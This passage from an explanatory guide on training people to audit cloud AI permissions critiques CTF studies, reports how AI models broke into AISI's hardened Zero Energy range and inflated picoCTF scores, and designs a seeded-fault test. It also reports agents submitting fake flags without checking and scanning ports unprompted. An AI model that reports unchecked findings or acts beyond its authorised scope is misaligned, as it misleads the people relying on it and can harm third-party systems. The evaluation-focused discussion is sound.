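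Twelve students solved the first game and nobody solved the second. Even so, eight of the 15 said 15 minutes was long enough for the second game, so an organiser shouldn't rely on players' opinions to set a time limit.

After playing, more students agreed that these games are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. Agreement that the games are a good way to learn security fell slightly. Students reported on a questionnaire whether they had learned something, but the study didn't test their knowledge or include a comparison group. The recruitment posters were also aimed at security or CTF enthusiasts, and 14 of the 15 students had used a CTF platform before. The study therefore shows that a few enthusiasts came to see the games as a good way to learn machine learning, but it can't show that the games taught anyone to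 recognise a poisoned model.

The evidence for a link between students' field of study and their liking for CTFs as a way to learn is also weaker than Kakkad and colleagues report. They give a p-value of 0.006 from Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as unlikely as the observed one, but the published formula includes only the observed pattern. When the other equally or less likely patterns are included, the study's own counts give about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The survey of professionals has the same error, and the corrected value for its link between security education and concern about attacks is also about 0.07.

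Kakkad and colleagues cite earlier studies of security games in general. Students in one course found the challenges hard, but most said they had learned something new. Two other studies found that competitive games increased students' interest in security. As the paper describes them, none of these studies tested whether players later found more faults in a cloud AI service.

### When there may be nothing to find

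The main objection to these games is that players know there is a flag and that somebody left a way to reach it, so they should keep looking when they get stuck. An assessor who opens the shop's accounts doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop and report that they found nothing. Players can also stop at the first fault that leads to the flag, but an assessor who did that would miss the rest.

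Most games also don't punish false alarms. In The Price of Oak, a player can submit several wrong memory IDs without penalty. An assessor who reports several harmless settings wastes the engineers' time, and they may take the next report less seriously.

The objection matters less for beginners than for people who will soon review accounts alone. Beginners need to see an overly broad policy before they can judge that a policy is sound, and the promise of a flag gives them a reason to keep trying. Three kinds of exercise can prepare people to review accounts alone.

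#### Exercises with no planted fault

The instructor gives the trainee four roles and explains that any number of them may be faulty, or none. One role has the same unavoidable wildcard on `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken` as the returns agent's role. To answer correctly, the trainee must say that this role is sound and list the checks that support this. In some rounds, all four roles should be sound.

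An instructor can't be certain that an environment has no faults, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two AI models broke into it in every completed run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An instructor should therefore investigate an unexpected finding before marking it as a false alarm.

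#### Graded reports

The trainee writes a report instead of submitting a flag, and two instructors grade it separately without seeing the trainee's name. They check whether the evidence supports each finding, whether the most dangerous attack path comes first, whether the fix would break anything, and whether the trainee says what they didn't check. Writing a report is close to the real work, but grading it takes time. If each instructor spends half an hour on each of 20 reports, the grading takes 20 hours of their combined time, whereas a scoring program checks flags instantly.

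#### Repair tasks

A repair task tests whether the player can remove a fault without breaking the application, as in the final task of The Price of Oak. Some contests now include repair tasks. In *NDC Sydney 2026 AI Wargame Winners*, Hamza describes one in which players exploited and fixed vulnerabilities in AI applications. But a player given a repair task knows that something is broken, so these tasks can't replace exercises in which there may be nothing to find.

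### What AI players do to a score

A scoreboard used to be reasonable evidence of skill, though poor evidence of learning. AI has weakened that evidence of skill. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of records from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon runs for students and independent learners. More than 14,000 people took part in 2026.

| Measure | Earlier contests, from 2021 | 2026 |
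|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and 50th place | 1,000 to 5,150 points | None |
| Median time until somebody first solved a hard challenge | 40 to 340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average share of the field that solved a hard challenge | Usually 5% to 7% | Over 18% |

The top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only their speed separated them. Kearns and colleagues infer that AI was the main cause of this result. They argue that leaked answers would have produced clusters of later solves among weaker players, and that the challenges were no easier than before. Some players also told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. The inference is convincing, but the platform can't track the tools players use on their own computers, so its records can't be used to determine how much AI any one player used.

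The records are less informative about learning. Among people who competed in both 2021 and 2022, 84% improved their percentile, or position relative to the field. Among those whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% did. This could be because people who rely on AI learn less, but percentiles also stay the same when all players improve equally. The later group was also larger and probably less specialised. Only a test without AI could show whether the returning players had become more skilled.

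#### People with and without AI

In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams with AI and teams without it. Its report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, found that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. The strongest team without AI solved all 36 challenges, while the strongest team with AI solved 32.

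Hack The Box concludes that AI speeds up experts without replacing them. The company sells training for security staff, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. It also doesn't say in the brief that it assigned teams to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

In a 2026 contest for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that this doesn't prove the agents put those teams near the top. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner.

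The 2025 result is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model received a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and had to do its own security research and build its own tools. Zorz reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

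AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop the attack. The network also had no cloud identity provider, so the test doesn't directly measure how well the models review cloud permissions. Still, noticing that a star covers every memory in an account is much easier than breaking into Zero Energy. An organiser should assume that a current model can solve a beginners' exercise, and test this before using the exercise's scores to judge anyone.

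#### Bans and separate scoreboards

In 2026, Hackfest, a Canadian security event, tried separate scoreboards for players who used AI and players who didn't. Both groups had the same challenges. dax (2026), who leads the contest, reports in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* that twice as many players chose the contest without AI. Those players liked not having to use agents to keep up, but the organisers had to act as "AI police", and some organisers were uncomfortable questioning teams that might be cheating. dax plans a similar split the following year. Writing a second set of challenges for the AI players would have required twice as many designers or twice as much work from each.

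LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI altogether. One of its founders told EPFL that players welcomed the ban and that it made differences in skill visible again.

sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* describes how an organiser of another contest looked for secret AI use. Several challenges should have taken a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. If a team solved one too quickly, the organisers could look more closely at its other answers and ask for a written explanation. Players also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so they couldn't claim to have been saving them up. The method can miss a patient cheat who waits half an hour, and it can cast suspicion on an unusually fast expert.

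Others doubt that the old format can recover. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who won Australia's largest CTF several times, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. The security company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 to support better formats. Its *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) calls current contests "pay-to-win" because a new model can solve a challenge that took somebody months to write.

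### Which skills are still worth training

A high score in an unsupervised online contest no longer shows that a person is skilled, because they may have used AI. A score earned alone in a supervised room, without AI, shows that the person can do the tasks in that contest. When contestants are allowed to use AI, the score measures the person and the tools together. That can be useful to an employer whose staff will use AI at work, but the employer also needs to know what the AI would have scored alone.

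Speed at typing commands, writing routine scripts and searching long policies by hand matters less than it did. Several other skills matter more:

- Checking an AI's findings. The picoCTF players whose agents submitted fake flags didn't do this. An assessor has to reproduce a fault before reporting it.
- Keeping an agent within the scope. Some picoCTF agents scanned ports automatically. In a real assessment, an agent that scanned the wrong address could break the provider's rules or another company's system.
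- Finding out what a permission is for. The policy of the shop's data scientist doesn't reveal which jobs the data scientist runs, so somebody has to ask.
- Deciding what to fix first, and explaining the decision to people who will have to change their work.

People still need to practise the basics by hand, because they can't check an AI's reading of a policy if they can't read one themselves. Kearns and colleagues cite research on AI-assisted learning in which better results with AI didn't reliably carry over to work without it. Players may also hand over more work to the AI than they planned. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people in an on-site contest and found that teams gave the AI larger parts of the work as the contest went on.

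In the shop's class, players could do the three attack stages without AI and then use AI for the repair. In the discussion, each player would explain why the repair works and show one AI suggestion that they rejected or tested.

### A test with seeded faults

An employer can measure whether training helps people find faults by planting known ones in a practice account. Suppose the shop has 12 employees to train. It builds two versions of the account, A and B, with different faults of similar difficulty. Each version has 10 faults and 10 safe settings that look suspicious, such as these:

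| Seeded fault | Safe setting that resembles it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot role with `bedrock:*` on every resource | An agent role whose only wildcard is on `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken` |
| A user who can pass any role to SageMaker | A user who can pass only one role, which has few permissions |
| A code interpreter that can read contracts and that any agent can use | A code interpreter with no role |
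| An Ollama server that answers without a login | A proxy that refuses callers without a key |
| A training job that can overwrite its own training data | A training job that can only read the data |

The practice account needs the same isolation as any other exercise. For the Ollama fault, the organiser uses a separate test network to stand in for the internet and lets only that network connect to the server, so that nobody on the real internet can use it.

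#### Running the test

1. Each employee reviews one version for three hours and writes a report. Nobody tells them how many faults there are, and they don't see the answers afterwards.

2. The shop randomly assigns six employees to take the class first. The other six wait. Within each group, half of the employees had version A in the first session and half had version B. Otherwise, an easier second version could look like improvement.

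3. After the class, all 12 review the version they haven't seen.

4. Two people mark the reports without knowing who wrote them, who took the class or which session they came from. A finding counts only if the report names the resource and explains what somebody could do with it.

The comparison group determines what the test can show. If the other six do nothing while they wait, the shop learns whether the class is better than no training. To learn whether a game teaches better than reading, the shop would have the other six spend the same two hours reading about the same faults.

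Everyone should have the same access to the same AI model in both sessions. The organiser also runs that model alone on both versions several times. If it finds eight faults, an employee who uses it and also finds eight hasn't shown that they can add anything.

#### Reading the results

Suppose the groups have these average results:

| Group | Faults found before, out of 10 | Faults found after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
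|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six employees who took the class | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Six employees who waited | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The trained employees found three more faults after the class than before it. The untrained employees also found one more, perhaps because they now knew what kind of test to expect. The estimated effect of the class is therefore two faults, or 20% of the total.

False alarms need counting too, because an employee who reported every setting would find all 10 faults. In this example, the trained employees made four more reports each, and three of those reports identified real faults. If they had found three more faults but raised 10 more false alarms, the class might have taught them only to be suspicious.

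#### How little a dozen people can show

Finding two more faults out of 10 would be a valuable improvement, but 12 people are too few to establish it. Employees improve by different amounts for many reasons, including how tired they are that day. If the standard deviation of their improvements (a measure of how widely results spread) were two faults, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the class would be about −0.6 to 4.6 faults, which means the class might have helped a great deal or not at all.

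To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of two faults, the shop would need about 17 people in each group. For an effect of one fault, it would need about 64. Few companies have that many people to train at once, but they can repeat the same test with each new class and combine the results. They should keep the accounts secret between classes and record any changes to the AI model or the exercise.

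A study of 12 people can detect a very large effect. There are 924 ways to divide them into two groups of six, so if the class made no difference, the chance that all six trained employees would improve more than all six others would be 1 in 924.

The results for each fault are useful even with a small group. If five of the six trained employees find the chatbot's wildcard but none finds the code interpreter, the instructor should review how the class teaches interpreters. The fault may also have been planted badly, so the instructor should ask the employees what they saw there.

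The shop can then train the six who waited. If it can delay their class for three months and first test everyone on a third version of the account, it will also get some evidence of whether the improvement lasts.
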